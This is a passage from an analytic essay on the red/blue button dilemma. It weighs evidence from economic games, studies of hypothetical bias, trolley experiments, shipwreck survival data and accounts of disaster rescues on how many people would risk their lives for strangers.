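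Others doubt that blue can win. Agarwal argues that the case for red holds even for people who value others' lives above their own. This is true for a voter who is confident that blue will lose badly, but not in general, by the earlier break-even calculation. Agarwal mentions the decisive vote in a footnote but assumes that it rarely changes the answer.

Some red pressers object to the idea of a rescue, because nobody would be in danger if everyone pressed red. A commenter on the Freethought Blogs post *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* (2026) compared blue pressers to the followers of Jim Jones, the cult leader behind the 1978 mass deaths at Jonestown, and wanted to talk people out of an "insane suicide pact". Kreuder presents a milder objection, that pressing blue is foolhardy because it risks a life for a tiny improvement in other people's chances.

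A survey could separate these motives by changing the question, since each one should weaken under a different change:

| Button | Motive | A change that should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Saving strangers | The voter knows the result will not be close |
| Blue | Saving relatives | The voter's relatives do not have to vote |
| Blue | Avoiding guilt | The voter will never learn the result |
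| Blue | Looking good | Nobody can see how the person answers the survey |
| Blue | Not wanting to live among red pressers | The voter would start a new life among people who never voted |
| Red | Self-preservation | Losing blue pressers forfeit £1 instead of dying |
| Red | Duty to dependants | Someone else will look after them |
| Red | Doubt that blue can win | A credible poll shows 70% for blue |
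| Red | Belief that nobody need be at risk | Some people have already pressed blue by accident |

### A risk that could not pay

In *Unrewarded Cooperation*, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025) turned the 2023 pill poll into a game for small sums of money. They recruited 98 people through Prolific and split them into groups of seven. Each player chose between a circle and a triangle. In the main version, one shape paid £1 for certain, and the other paid £1 if at least four players chose it and nothing otherwise. The shapes swapped roles between groups so that neither option had a more appealing label. Each group played ten rounds and saw the totals after each one.

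In the first round, 71% of the 42 people who played the main version took the risk, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Over all ten rounds, the risky option reached its threshold 90% of the time. Age, sex and family wealth did not predict who took the risk.

Several selfish explanations for taking the risk fail. Repetition gave players no financial reason to take it, because the risky choice could never pay more than the safe £1 in any round. People who chose at random would have split evenly between the shapes. A taste for gambling doesn't explain the result either, since gamblers risk a loss for the chance of a bigger prize, and there was none.

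Even mild concern for others could explain why players take the risk. Suppose a player thinks each of the other six is 70% likely to take it. There is a 7% chance that fewer than three will, in which case joining them costs the player £1, and an 18.5% chance that exactly three will, in which case joining them saves each of the three £1. On average, the player loses 7p and saves the others 56p, so anyone who values £1 for another player at 13p or more of their own money should take the risk. If the player thinks the others are only 50% likely to take it, that figure rises to 37p.

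Konovalov and colleagues used a more general model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002), in which people may also care especially about whoever ends up with least. Like the earlier break-even calculation, it predicts that changing the stakes makes no difference. But over the ten rounds, 70% of choices in the main version were risky, compared with 59% when a failed risk still paid 50p and 44% when success and safety both paid £2. The researchers adjusted the model to fit these results, which may be premature because only the drop to 44% was statistically significant, and it came from just two groups. In the first round, 71% took the risk in both the £2 version and the main version.

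Far more people took the risk in Konovalov's experiment than in Heinemann and colleagues', where only about 14% did so when both options paid €15. Differences in design may help explain the gap. Heinemann's list of rising sure sums drew attention to the safe choice, whereas Konovalov's players faced one choice at a time, for much less money, and knew they would play again with the same people. An experiment by Mamadou Gueye, Nicolas Quérou and Raphael Soubeyran (2020) found a rate between the two. Players who could safely earn the most by holding back contributed 26% of the time, although their contributions could also increase the group's total earnings. The share of people who will take an unrewarded risk for others depends a lot on how the experiment presents the choice.

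Concern for others is the most plausible explanation Konovalov and colleagues were left with, but they did not measure altruism separately. No study appears to have compared people's tolerance for risk with their choices in a game like this. Risk tolerance cannot give a selfish person a reason to press blue, but it might matter among altruists. If two people care equally about strangers and expect the same share of people to press blue, the more cautious one might press red.

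### Giving without strategy

Dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to give another, measure generosity more directly. Christoph Engel (2011) combined the results of more than 100 papers and found that people gave away 28% of their money on average. About 36% gave nothing, and 17% gave exactly half.

In most of these games, giving someone a dollar costs a dollar. James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) varied that price, making a token sometimes worth more to the recipient than to the giver and sometimes less. Nearly a quarter of their 176 students kept everything at any price. Only about 6% always gave the tokens to whichever person would get more money from them, as someone would if they valued a stranger's money as much as their own. *I Choose For You* (2026) classed 20% of 267 participants as selfish in choices with uncertain payoffs, because they repeatedly preferred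 even a chance of a reward for themselves to a reward for someone else.

Most people therefore seem to give a stranger's interests some weight, but less than their own. If the same is true when lives are at stake, which button fits a person's values will often depend on what they expect others to choose.

Some people give in these games because they don't want to disappoint anyone. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let people quit a $10 dictator game and take $9 instead. The recipient then got nothing and never found out about the game. About a third took the $9, though they could have kept all $10 by playing and giving nothing. Almost nobody quit when the recipient would not have known about the game anyway. People like these might press blue to avoid feeling that they had let others down, even if they care little about the others' welfare.

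### Social value orientation

Psychologists often measure concern for others by asking people to divide points between themselves and a stranger. They call the result a person's social value orientation. Pletzer and colleagues describe a test with nine questions like this one:

| Option | Points for self | Points for the other person | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | Prosocial |
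| B | 560 | 300 | Individualistic |
| C | 490 | 90 | Competitive |

A person who makes the same type of choice at least six times is classified as that type. Competitors, about 12% of the population, give up some of their own points to finish further ahead of others. In a paid version of the button dilemma, an individualist with the decisive vote would have no preference between the two options, whereas a competitor would choose the safe one so that the others lost their money.

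*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between a prosocial orientation and cooperation. If half of a population were prosocial and half cooperated, this correlation would mean that 65% of prosocial people and 35% of the others cooperated. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in those that did, so unpaid polls may exaggerate how much more prosocial people cooperate than others. The correlation was no larger in one-shot games than in repeated ones.

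If the link were equally strong for the buttons, the argument about living among red pressers would be weaker. Suppose half the population is prosocial and just under half presses blue. Blue loses, but about 35% of the survivors are prosocial, because many prosocial people pressed red and many selfish people pressed blue.

Pletzer and colleagues found that prosocial people cooperate more partly because they expect more cooperation from others. Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel proposed in 1977 that people cooperate only if they want a good joint result and also expect others to help bring it about. If that is right, a generous person who expects little cooperation would press red, and a test of generosity alone would not predict that choice.

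Other personality measures do no better. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 770 studies of 51 traits and found that the traits' overall correlations with generous or cooperative behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. A much smaller meta-analysis with the same main title found that agreeable people and those open to new experiences behaved more generously, but found no such link for the other three "Big Five" traits.

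These results may not carry over to the buttons. Thielmann and colleagues left out coordination games, in which players' interests largely coincide. In the games they included, the traits that mattered most were mainly those related to exploiting others, but red pressers gain nothing from other people's blue votes. One button press is also weak evidence of someone's character, because people are only partly consistent from one game to another. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.40 between the same person's choices in different games, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 when people repeat the same game.

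### Instinct and second thoughts

Soave suspects that blue appeals to people who think for only a few seconds, which is related to an older dispute about whether people cooperate by instinct. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) found that people who decided faster in a one-shot public goods game gave more, and that people told to decide within ten seconds gave more than those told to wait at least ten. They think cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, but that people who stop to think realise it won't benefit them in a one-shot game. Agarwal similarly suggests that instinctive blue votes are "cached social policies" such as protecting the vulnerable.

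Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the time-limit experiment in 21 laboratories. Among participants who kept to the time rules, those told to hurry gave about 10 percentage points more. But two thirds of the people told to hurry missed the deadline. With everyone included, there was almost no difference, with the hurried group giving 0.4 percentage points less.

Leaving out people who miss a deadline can make a time limit seem to change how much people give when it has no effect. Suppose a third of people are quick and give 60% of their money, while the rest are slow and give 45%, and a time limit doesn't change what anyone gives. With everyone included, the hurried and unhurried groups both give 50% on average. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group only, that group appears to give 60%, ten points more than the other. Including everyone avoids this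 problem but makes a real effect harder to detect, because most of the "hurried" group did not hurry. Rand raised this objection in a reply to the replication.

Evidence from meta-analyses is mixed on whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies that used time limits, distraction and other methods to encourage intuition or deliberation. People cooperated 17% more under intuition when cooperation could not benefit them, but no more when it could. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect. There was no clear effect without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. Such instructions may simply suggest to people that they ought to be generous.

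Speed may instead bring out whatever a person already prefers. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, combined eight studies with 5,232 participants and found that faster decisions were more cooperative among prosocial people and less cooperative among individualists. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) describes a similar pattern in a game where players could lose time before escaping by helping others. In simulated emergencies, prosocial players tended to help more and individualists tended to become more selfish.

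A fast blue vote is therefore not necessarily careless, and more time to think might not turn a blue majority red. No published experiment appears to have set a time limit for the button question itself. An experiment that did would have to check that participants understood the rules.

### Do red pressers have worse characters?

Agarwal writes that people who press red give more antisocial answers to survey questions on average, but he names no survey, and no published survey with that result appears to exist. Agarwal may mean the poll of 14,000 people that TBPN described. The claim is weak evidence about the two groups without the questions, the sample or the size of the difference.

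Agarwal also offers the explanation that blue pressers may be flattering themselves in both answers while red pressers are more candid. Suppose a fifth of people always give flattering answers, so they choose blue and deny ever having cheated anyone. The others answer honestly and split evenly between the buttons, and half of each group admit to cheating. Then 50% of red pressers but only 33% of blue pressers admit to cheating, even if the flatterers have cheated as often as everyone else.

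A better test would compare people's button choices with how much they give away in a paid dictator game, because a generous answer would then cost them money.

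## Do stated choices predict choices with real consequences?

People usually say they would be more generous than they are when the stakes are real. A real button vote would therefore probably produce fewer blue presses than a poll, but nobody knows whether blue would lose its majority. The closest tests so far put social media accounts and a few pounds at stake, and the risky option won in both.

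### A vote with accounts at stake

The vote most like the real choice took place on Glosso, a small social network run by Aella, who is well known on X. According to Pirate Wires, Aella picked 10% of the site's users at random and had them choose red or blue. If less than half chose blue, "those accounts would be permanently banned". Pirate Wires reports "the same results" as in Urban's and MrBeast's polls, which would mean between 55% and 58% chose blue.

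Pirate Wires doesn't give the number of voters. A 57% share would have a margin of error of 3 points with 1,000 voters, but about 10 points with 100. If there were only 100, a site whose users were evenly split could easily have produced the same result. Picking users at random is still better than letting people decide whether to vote, as long as most of those picked took part.

The rule is also ambiguous. If "those accounts" meant every account Aella had picked, red would have protected nobody, and a selfish user should have pressed blue. Aella more likely threatened only the users who chose blue, as in the original dilemma, because 40% or more of the voters are unlikely to have pressed a red button that could only hurt them. Users may also have doubted that Aella would carry out the threat, since doing so could have removed nearly 5% of the site's members. Blue won, so the threat was not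 tested.

Someone banned from Glosso loses their posts and contacts but can join another site the same day. By the earlier break-even calculation, the Glosso vote would still be a reasonable model of the dilemma if w, the weight a voter gives to a stranger's loss relative to their own, were the same for accounts, pounds and lives. But someone might risk their account to save a few hundred other people's accounts but refuse to risk their life to save a few hundred strangers.

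### A few pounds at stake

Konovalov and colleagues concluded that their paid game reproduced the results of the online polls. In the first round, 71% of players took the risk, close to the 65% who chose blue in the pill poll that inspired the experiment. But with so few players, the true share could be as low as 57%, so real money might have deterred some people without the experiment detecting it.

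Everyone in the experiment played for money, so the comparison is between paid Prolific participants and unpaid X users. No study appears to have randomly assigned people to paid and unpaid versions of the button question.

### How much people overstate their generosity

For many other choices, economists have compared what people say they would do with what they do when the consequences are real. They call the difference hypothetical bias. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) summarises several reviews. In one, by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth (1999), 26 of 36 studies found that real stakes changed the typical answer on at least one measure. Another review covered 35 studies of how much people would pay for things, and 16 of those found a statistically significant gap.

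The gap is especially large when people say what they would pay for a public good, such as protecting the environment. One meta-analysis found that they overstated the amount by 35%, and another by 200%, to three times what they would really pay. Such a pledge is much like a blue vote in a poll, because both make a person look public-spirited without paying or risking anything.

Real money makes less difference to some other choices. Fitzgerald cites recent studies that found no clear change in how patient people were, how many safe gambles they chose or how well they did on a short reasoning test. It is hard to judge a person's kindness from those answers, so people have less reason to flatter themselves.

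A small hypothetical bias would be enough to eliminate blue's majority in Urban's poll. The majority would disappear if one in seven of the people who chose blue pressed red in a real vote and nobody switched the other way. In YouGov's red and blue version, 77% chose blue, leaving out the unsure, and about a third of them could switch to red before blue lost its majority.

Nicholas Epley and David Dunning ran a prisoner's dilemma in which 84% of one group said they would cooperate, but only 61% of another group did so when playing for money, a share 27% lower. If blue fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 77% to 56% in YouGov's survey and from 58% to 42% in Urban's poll. Sales at Epley and Dunning's charity flower stall fell 48% short of students' promises, and a drop that large would make blue lose in both. These estimates assume that the bias would be as large for the buttons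 as it was in those studies, which nobody has tested.

### Real shocks

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) compared real and imagined choices about physical harm. Some participants started with £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken or prevent a painful electric shock to a stranger. The researchers then multiplied whatever was left by up to ten, so a person who spent nothing might leave with £200. Others only imagined being in this position.

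People who faced the real choice kept more of the money and let the stranger suffer more than people who only imagined it. FeldmanHall and colleagues had predicted this, though they thought most people would expect the opposite. When the money is imaginary, people give up little by choosing not to hurt anyone. In a second study, people's hypothetical answers were closer to real behaviour when they were given more detail about the situation. Urban's question has almost no detail, so a poll that described the private room, the voter's family and what would happen after a blue defeat might predict a real vote better.

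Real consequences don't always make people more selfish. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) adapted the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Students in the laboratory saw two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, a machine would give the five mice a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine did not really shock any mice, but the students didn't know that.

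About 84% of the students, who thought the consequences were real, pressed the button to help the greater number, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined the choice. The students had nothing to lose by pressing it except perhaps their peace of mind, whereas FeldmanHall's participants had to pay to spare the stranger. Pressing blue also risks a personal loss, so FeldmanHall's experiment is the better guide to that choice.

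### Predicting the total and predicting individuals

Before coming to the laboratory, the students in the mouse experiment had also answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict who would press the button. But according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, among students who pressed it, those who had favoured saving the greater number in the questionnaire did so faster and with fewer doubts.

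The mouse experiment tested whether opinions about one dilemma predict behaviour in another. It does not show that people are unable to predict their own behaviour, because nobody had asked these students beforehand what they would do about the mice. Only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button, which also makes a modest link hard to detect. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment in which people decided who would receive real electric shocks, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did moderately predict what people did.

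A poll can get the total right and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would press blue and 40 say red. If 15 people from each group switch in the real vote, blue still gets 60 votes, but the poll was wrong about 30 people. A poll can also be right about most individuals and wrong about the outcome. If 15 people switch from blue to red and nobody switches the other way, the poll was right about 85 people, but blue gets only 45 votes and loses.

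Armin Falk and colleagues (2023) gave students in Bonn a long list of survey questions and had them make choices with real money at stake, then kept the questions that best predicted those choices. One question about altruism asks how much of an unexpected €1,000 a person would give to a good cause. A question like this can help identify the more generous people even if nearly everyone exaggerates how much they would give. It would be less useful for predicting whether more than half of a group will vote a certain way.

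No poll could predict every individual's choice, because people don't always repeat their own choices when the stakes are real. In Konovalov's game, 36% of players took the risk in all ten rounds, 46% took it in some rounds, and 18% never did. About a third of the participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* changed their decision when they faced the same dilemma again, mostly to share the harm more equally.

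### Comparisons between groups

Real stakes could change who presses blue, and why, without changing blue's total. Suppose a poll finds 70% for blue with Urban's wording and 60% with the danger wording, while a real vote would give 60% and 70%. The poll would be wrong about which wording helps blue, but comparing only the averages would make hypothetical answers look reliable, because both averages are 65%.

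Fitzgerald argues that economists often find the same average with real and hypothetical stakes and wrongly conclude that they need not pay people in later experiments. Most of those later experiments measure the difference between conditions, not a single average. In a new analysis of three earlier studies, Fitzgerald found that hypothetical stakes sometimes shifted the average in one direction and the difference between conditions in the other.

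An earlier experiment with a real version of the trolley problem had a similar result, as Colman (2019) pointed out in a comment on the mouse experiment. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman (2014) described a small game show in which pressing a button would make one person lose out to spare others, then staged it for real. In the staged show, more people favored pressing the button when the choice was a player's than when it was an audience member's. People who had only read about the show leaned the other way.

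The gap between Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's survey could therefore grow, shrink or reverse in a real vote. For example, if Democrats say blue partly because their friends see it as the decent answer, they might be more likely than Republicans to change their minds once their own lives were at risk.

### Paid and unpaid generosity

In the largest of these experiments that paid some people and not others, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025, *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*) asked 1,195 British residents on Prolific to divide £1 with a stranger. They paid all 380 people in one group according to their decisions, paid one in ten of the 406 people in a second group, and told the 409 people in a third that the money was hypothetical. Four years later they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants.

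| Who received real money | Average share given away, £1 | Average share given away, £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About 42% | 31% |
| One person in ten | About 42% | 42% |
| Nobody | About 42% | 41% |

Playing for a real £1 did not change the average amount given, but it did change the spread. Fewer unpaid participants gave away everything, and more of them chose an equal split, which is the obvious fair answer and cost them nothing. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had instead expected people with nothing at stake to answer more carelessly.

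With £5 at stake, people who were certain to be paid gave £1.57 on average, about 50p less than the other two groups. A one-in-ten chance of payment had no visible effect, perhaps because a tenth of £5 is only 50p. Brañas-Garza and colleagues concluded that £1 is too little for people to treat as real money. If they are right, the £1 version of Konovalov's game may have been more like a poll than it seemed, even though ten rounds could add up to £10.

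The two dictator experiments took place years apart, and the £1 version came after some other tasks, so they differ in more than the size of the sum. But the unpaid groups gave about the same share both times, which makes it less likely that the later participants were simply less generous.

Some people who were supposed to be playing for nothing may have thought the money was real. In a third experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues used three different wordings to tell 299 people that they were not playing for real money, and asked how likely a real payment was. The average estimate was 40% among people told to "imagine" the situation, 30% among those who read that payments were hypothetical, and 10% among those told plainly that the money was not real.

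The wording also affected generosity. People who read that payments were hypothetical gave £1.64 out of £5, while those who read that the money was not real gave £2.03. Experiments that only call their payments hypothetical may therefore understate hypothetical bias. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also argue that what people believed about payment mattered more than what they read. This is doubtful, because only 18 people were certain they would be paid, and the differences between believers and doubters were small enough to be due to chance.

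People who answer a poll on X know that their answer won't put their lives at risk. In this respect, the button polls resemble the version with the plainest wording, in which people were most generous.

### Larger stakes

The fall from 42% to 31% fits earlier research. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), among other work, as evidence that people give away a smaller share of larger sums. The amount can still rise, and in their own experiment people who were certain to be paid gave away 42p of £1 and almost four times as much of £5. But a falling share suggests that people put less weight on a stranger's gain relative to their own as the sums grow, whereas the break-even calculation uses a constant weight, w.

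If w keeps falling as the stakes rise, results from games for £1 will overstate how many people would press blue with their lives at stake. Konovalov's players who expected 70% of the others to take the risk needed to value a stranger's pound at only 13p of their own money to justify taking it too. Many people might value a stranger's money that much when £1 is at stake but not when a month's wages are.

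Many people still cooperate when the sums are large. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) found that 53% of contestants chose to split. Contestants cooperated most when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, even if it was more than anyone would win in a laboratory.

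Stealing weakly dominates splitting on the show, just as red weakly dominates blue for a selfish voter, but for a different reason. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so the only selfish reason to steal is greed. A selfish voter chooses red only out of fear of ending up worse off with blue. The show is evidence that about half of people will pass up a chance of a large sum to be fair to someone they have just met, in front of a television audience. It is not evidence of how many would risk what they already have.

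### From small sums to survival

These studies suggest that blue would get a smaller share of the vote in a real vote than in a poll. Most of the studies in which being generous meant giving something up found less generosity when the sacrifice was real, and the one that found no difference used only £1. The mouse experiment went the other way, but its students had no money or safety to give up. The Glosso vote and Konovalov's game show that a majority can still choose the risky option when they have a little to lose. Neither had an unpaid comparison group, so they can't show how much the real stakes reduced support for that option.

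The size of the drop is much harder to estimate, because money may be a poor guide to how people weigh lives. In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014), people could earn money by accepting real electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. They gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. On that evidence, w could be higher for bodily harm than for cash. But the participants were refusing to profit from someone else's pain, and a person can object strongly to that without feeling obliged to risk death in a rescue.

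People are also bad at imagining how they will behave when they are frightened. Gold and colleagues mention this "hot/cold empathy gap" as one reason why real and hypothetical judgements differ. They also cite an experiment in which people took more risks and made poorer use of information in the emotional version of a task. Terrified voters might therefore not choose red, the safe button, as reliably as they would expect when calm.

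The number of voters also differs. A player in one of Konovalov's groups of seven had perhaps a one-in-five chance of deciding the result, compared with one in billions for a button voter. In the break-even calculation, the two chances are equivalent if the expected number of people saved is the same, but voters may not see them that way. Someone who would risk £1 on a one-in-five chance of rescuing three people might treat a chance of one in several billion as zero, however many lives were at stake.

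Finally, voters in a real vote would know that everyone else faced real consequences too. If this led them to expect fewer blue votes, that alone could switch their own vote from blue to red, as a change of wording could. For example, a voter who gives a stranger's life 0.3 times the weight of their own, and is unsure of the blue share by ten points either way, should press blue if they expect a 50% blue share, but red if they think the threat of death will lower it to 45%.

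## What people do when their lives are in danger

No experiment can put people's lives at stake, so evidence about life-and-death choices has to come from real emergencies. In most of the shipwrecks economists have studied, men survived more often than women and children, and crew more often than passengers. But survivors of bombings mostly describe strangers helping one another. These records show that some people will risk death for others, but not how many would do so in a private vote.

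### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The Titanic took 160 minutes to sink after it hit an iceberg in April 1912. The Lusitania sank in less than 20 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915. The economists Frey, Savage and Torgler studied the Titanic first and then, in 2010, compared the two ships to see whether people behave less selfishly when they have more time. According to Time's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, they recorded each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and number of relatives aboard, and whether they survived.

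On the Titanic, 73% of women and 21% of men survived, so women were about three and a half times as likely to survive. CBS News mistakenly reported the percentage-point gap as a 53% higher probability for women. On the Lusitania, 37% of women and 40% of men survived. In KUER's *Why Didn't Passengers Panic on the Titanic* (2012), Savage attributed the difference to time. He said that "social order will take over" when a disaster lasts two and a half hours, but that people act on instinct when a ship sinks in under 17 minutes.

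The two ships differed in more than how fast they sank, though. The Lusitania soon tipped to one side, and Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* explains that this left half the lifeboats hanging too far from the deck to board easily and the other half hard to launch. Strength and agility therefore mattered more than on the Titanic. Both captains ordered that women and children go first. Officers on the Titanic reportedly shot at men who disobeyed, but *Every man for himself* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) found no sign that anyone enforced the order on the Lusitania.

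Frey and colleagues called the Titanic a rare, well-documented case in which "social norms were enforced". A man who gives up his lifeboat seat because an officer has a gun may not be choosing to risk his life for a stranger, whereas nobody in the button dilemma is forced to press blue.

Even on the Titanic, people did not follow the rule completely. The 712 survivors could have included all 535 women and children among the passengers, but 167 of those women and children died while 132 male passengers lived. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (2021) points out that calling the rule a failure because some women and children died would be too strict. Many third-class passengers had trouble reaching the boats, and most boats left with empty seats. Together, the boats could hold 1,178 people but saved only about 650, so some of the men who stood back could have boarded without taking anyone's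 place.

### Eighteen shipwrecks

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, the published version of their study, tested whether the Titanic was typical. They analysed 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. These are the shares who survived:

| | Titanic | Lusitania | The 16 other ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 40% | 37% |
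| Women | 75% | 37% | 27% |
| Children | 51% | 32% | 15% |
| Crew | 24% | 42% | 61% |

The Lusitania's figures for men and women cover everyone aboard, while the others cover only passengers. Only nine of the 16 other ships had separate records for children.

Women were clearly more likely than men to survive on two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, whose sinking in 1852 gave rise to the phrase "women and children first". They were clearly less likely to survive on 11 ships, and there was no clear difference on the other five. When Elinder and Erixson compared people on the same ship, leaving out the Titanic and the Lusitania, women's chance of survival was 17 percentage points lower than men's. Crew members' chance was 19 points higher than passengers', and seven of the 16 captains survived.

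Elinder and Erixson also estimate, using a statistical model, that women survived about half as often as men (18% against 35%). The actual rates for passengers, in the table, are closer together.

A captain's order to put women and children first may have helped women. Elinder and Erixson estimated that it improved their chances of survival, relative to men's, by about 10 percentage points. But captains gave this order on only three of the 16 ships. On two of them, the Arctic and the Northfleet, women were still at least 20 percentage points less likely than men to survive. On the third, the Birkenhead, women made up only 1.4% of the passengers.

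It is also unclear which ships belong in which group. On both the Lusitania and the Norge, a Danish ship that sank in 1904, the captain gave the order but Elinder and Erixson found no sign that anyone enforced it. Yet they counted the Lusitania as a ship with an order and the Norge as one without.

The study found no evidence for Savage's idea about time. Women did about as badly, relative to men, on ships that sank slowly as on ships that sank fast. A sample of 16 ships could easily miss a modest effect of speed, but it is better evidence than a comparison of two ships.

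### What survival rates reveal about motives

Elinder and Erixson reasoned that if everyone tries to save themselves, men should survive more often because they are stronger on average. They therefore took women's much lower survival rate as evidence that men rarely let women go first, and concluded that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in such disasters. Survival rates are good evidence of men's behavior on the Titanic, where women's huge advantage would be hard to explain unless they had priority. They are weaker evidence when men survive more often, because stronger people can do so without pushing anyone aside.

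Survival rates can be misleading about how people behaved in a shipwreck. On the Norge, the officers kept order and there are several stories of people helping each other, but only 10% of women survived, compared with 29% of men. Accounts of the Principessa Mafalda, an Italian liner that sank off Brazil in 1927, describe passengers looting and fighting over valuables, and 40 of the 42 people in the first lifeboat were reportedly crew. Yet 73% of women and 74% of men survived. The sea was calm and fairly warm, and other ships soon arrived.

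Crew members can also survive more often than passengers for innocent reasons. When the Empress of Ireland sank in 1914, 59% of the crew survived but only 21% of the passengers did. The official inquiry found no cowardice. The captain had called all hands on deck just before the collision, while the passengers were asleep. On the Titanic, crew members survived less often than passengers overall, because nearly all of the crew were men, but more often than male passengers. Frey and colleagues attributed this advantage to better information and easier access to the lifeboats, though the boats also needed crew to handle them.

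When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, 22% of men and 5% of women survived. Most of the dead seem never to have got out of the ship. Witnesses said that some people in the life rafts risked their own lives to pull others from the water, but the statistics don't distinguish those who did this and lived from survivors who helped nobody. Elinder and Erixson also found that people travelling in groups were less likely to survive. They may have stayed to look for one another, or groups may simply move more slowly.

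### Help among strangers

On 7 July 2005, bombs on three London Underground trains and a bus killed 56 people, including the bombers, and injured more than 700. The psychologist John Drury and his co-authors interviewed survivors and collected published accounts, covering 90 survivors and 56 witnesses in all. Most had been commuting among strangers, and many survivors were stuck underground for some time without contact with the emergency services. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019) reports that they often helped one another.

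Drury and his colleagues think that shared danger turns a crowd of strangers into a group. Passengers on an ordinary train have little in common beyond being in the same place, but when a bomb goes off, they face a common threat and start to think of themselves as "we". *Are we in this together?* (2023) describes how this new identity overrides the ones that usually divide people, and lists fires, floods and earthquakes in which survivors reported something similar. People who feel this way care more about the others and expect more help from them.

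In the button dilemma, a voter who felt part of a threatened group would give more weight to strangers' lives and expect a larger share of people to press blue, and both changes would favour pressing blue. But each voter is alone in a room and can escape the danger by pressing red. The passengers underground had no such escape, and many of them could comfort or bandage a stranger without adding much to their own danger.

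These studies rely on what survivors said afterwards. People who died cannot describe how others treated them, and people who pushed past the injured have little reason to volunteer for an interview. It is also hard to tell whether a feeling of unity led people to help or being helped created the feeling. News coverage and memorials may have strengthened that feeling later. *Manchester stands united* (Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi, 2026) extended the theory to people not directly affected by a 2017 terrorist attack in Manchester, but it also used interviews conducted after the event.

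Other evidence also suggests that disasters don't usually make people selfish. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) cites research on Hurricane Katrina that drew on interviews, documents and direct observation. It found that helping was by far the most common response, despite media reports of widespread disorder. Recent evacuees also cooperated a good deal in experimental games. A meta-analysis of 16 papers found that people affected by war were more cooperative than others in such games. But these games took place after the worst danger had passed, so they can't show how people choose when helping might kill them.

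The shipwreck and crowd studies are easier to reconcile if people's willingness to help depends on what they stand to lose. Someone who gives up the last seat in a lifeboat will probably die, while someone who stays with an injured passenger on a bombed train may lose only time. In the button dilemma, pressing blue is more like giving up the seat for a voter who thinks blue will lose, and more like staying on the train for one who is confident that blue will win.

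### Rescuers who risked their lives

The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission awards medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who voluntarily take extraordinary risks to save people whose safety is not their responsibility. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (2014), Rand and Epstein collected press interviews in which 51 medallists explained their decision to act. The medallists were aged 15 to 77, and 82% were men.

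About 300 people recruited online rated these statements, mixed with others about everyday decisions, on a scale from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). The medallists' statements averaged 2.6. Statements by people describing times when they had followed their intuition averaged 2.8, and those describing careful reasoning averaged 6.2. One medallist, a student who rescued a 69-year-old woman from a car in a flash flood, was "thankful I was able to act and not think about it".

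Some rescuers may have acted fast only because they had to. To check this, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to estimate how long each medallist had before it was too late. The typical estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and those medallists' accounts of their decisions sounded just as intuitive as the rest. But a minute is still not long to decide whether to risk one's life, and the people who made the estimates had not been there.

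People who act on instinct can still be aware of the danger. A 60-year-old man who tackled a knife attacker in a bakery called it "just instinct", but he also remembered thinking that the attacker could kill him. People may remember such moments as simpler than they were, and modest people may prefer to say they didn't think. In *Situational awareness and situational heroism* (2024), a man who fought the attacker near London Bridge in 2019 says he had trained himself since his youth to override his fear when someone needs help. Another man who fought the attacker, a prisoner, called his own actions "instinctive and selfless" when asking a parole board for early release.

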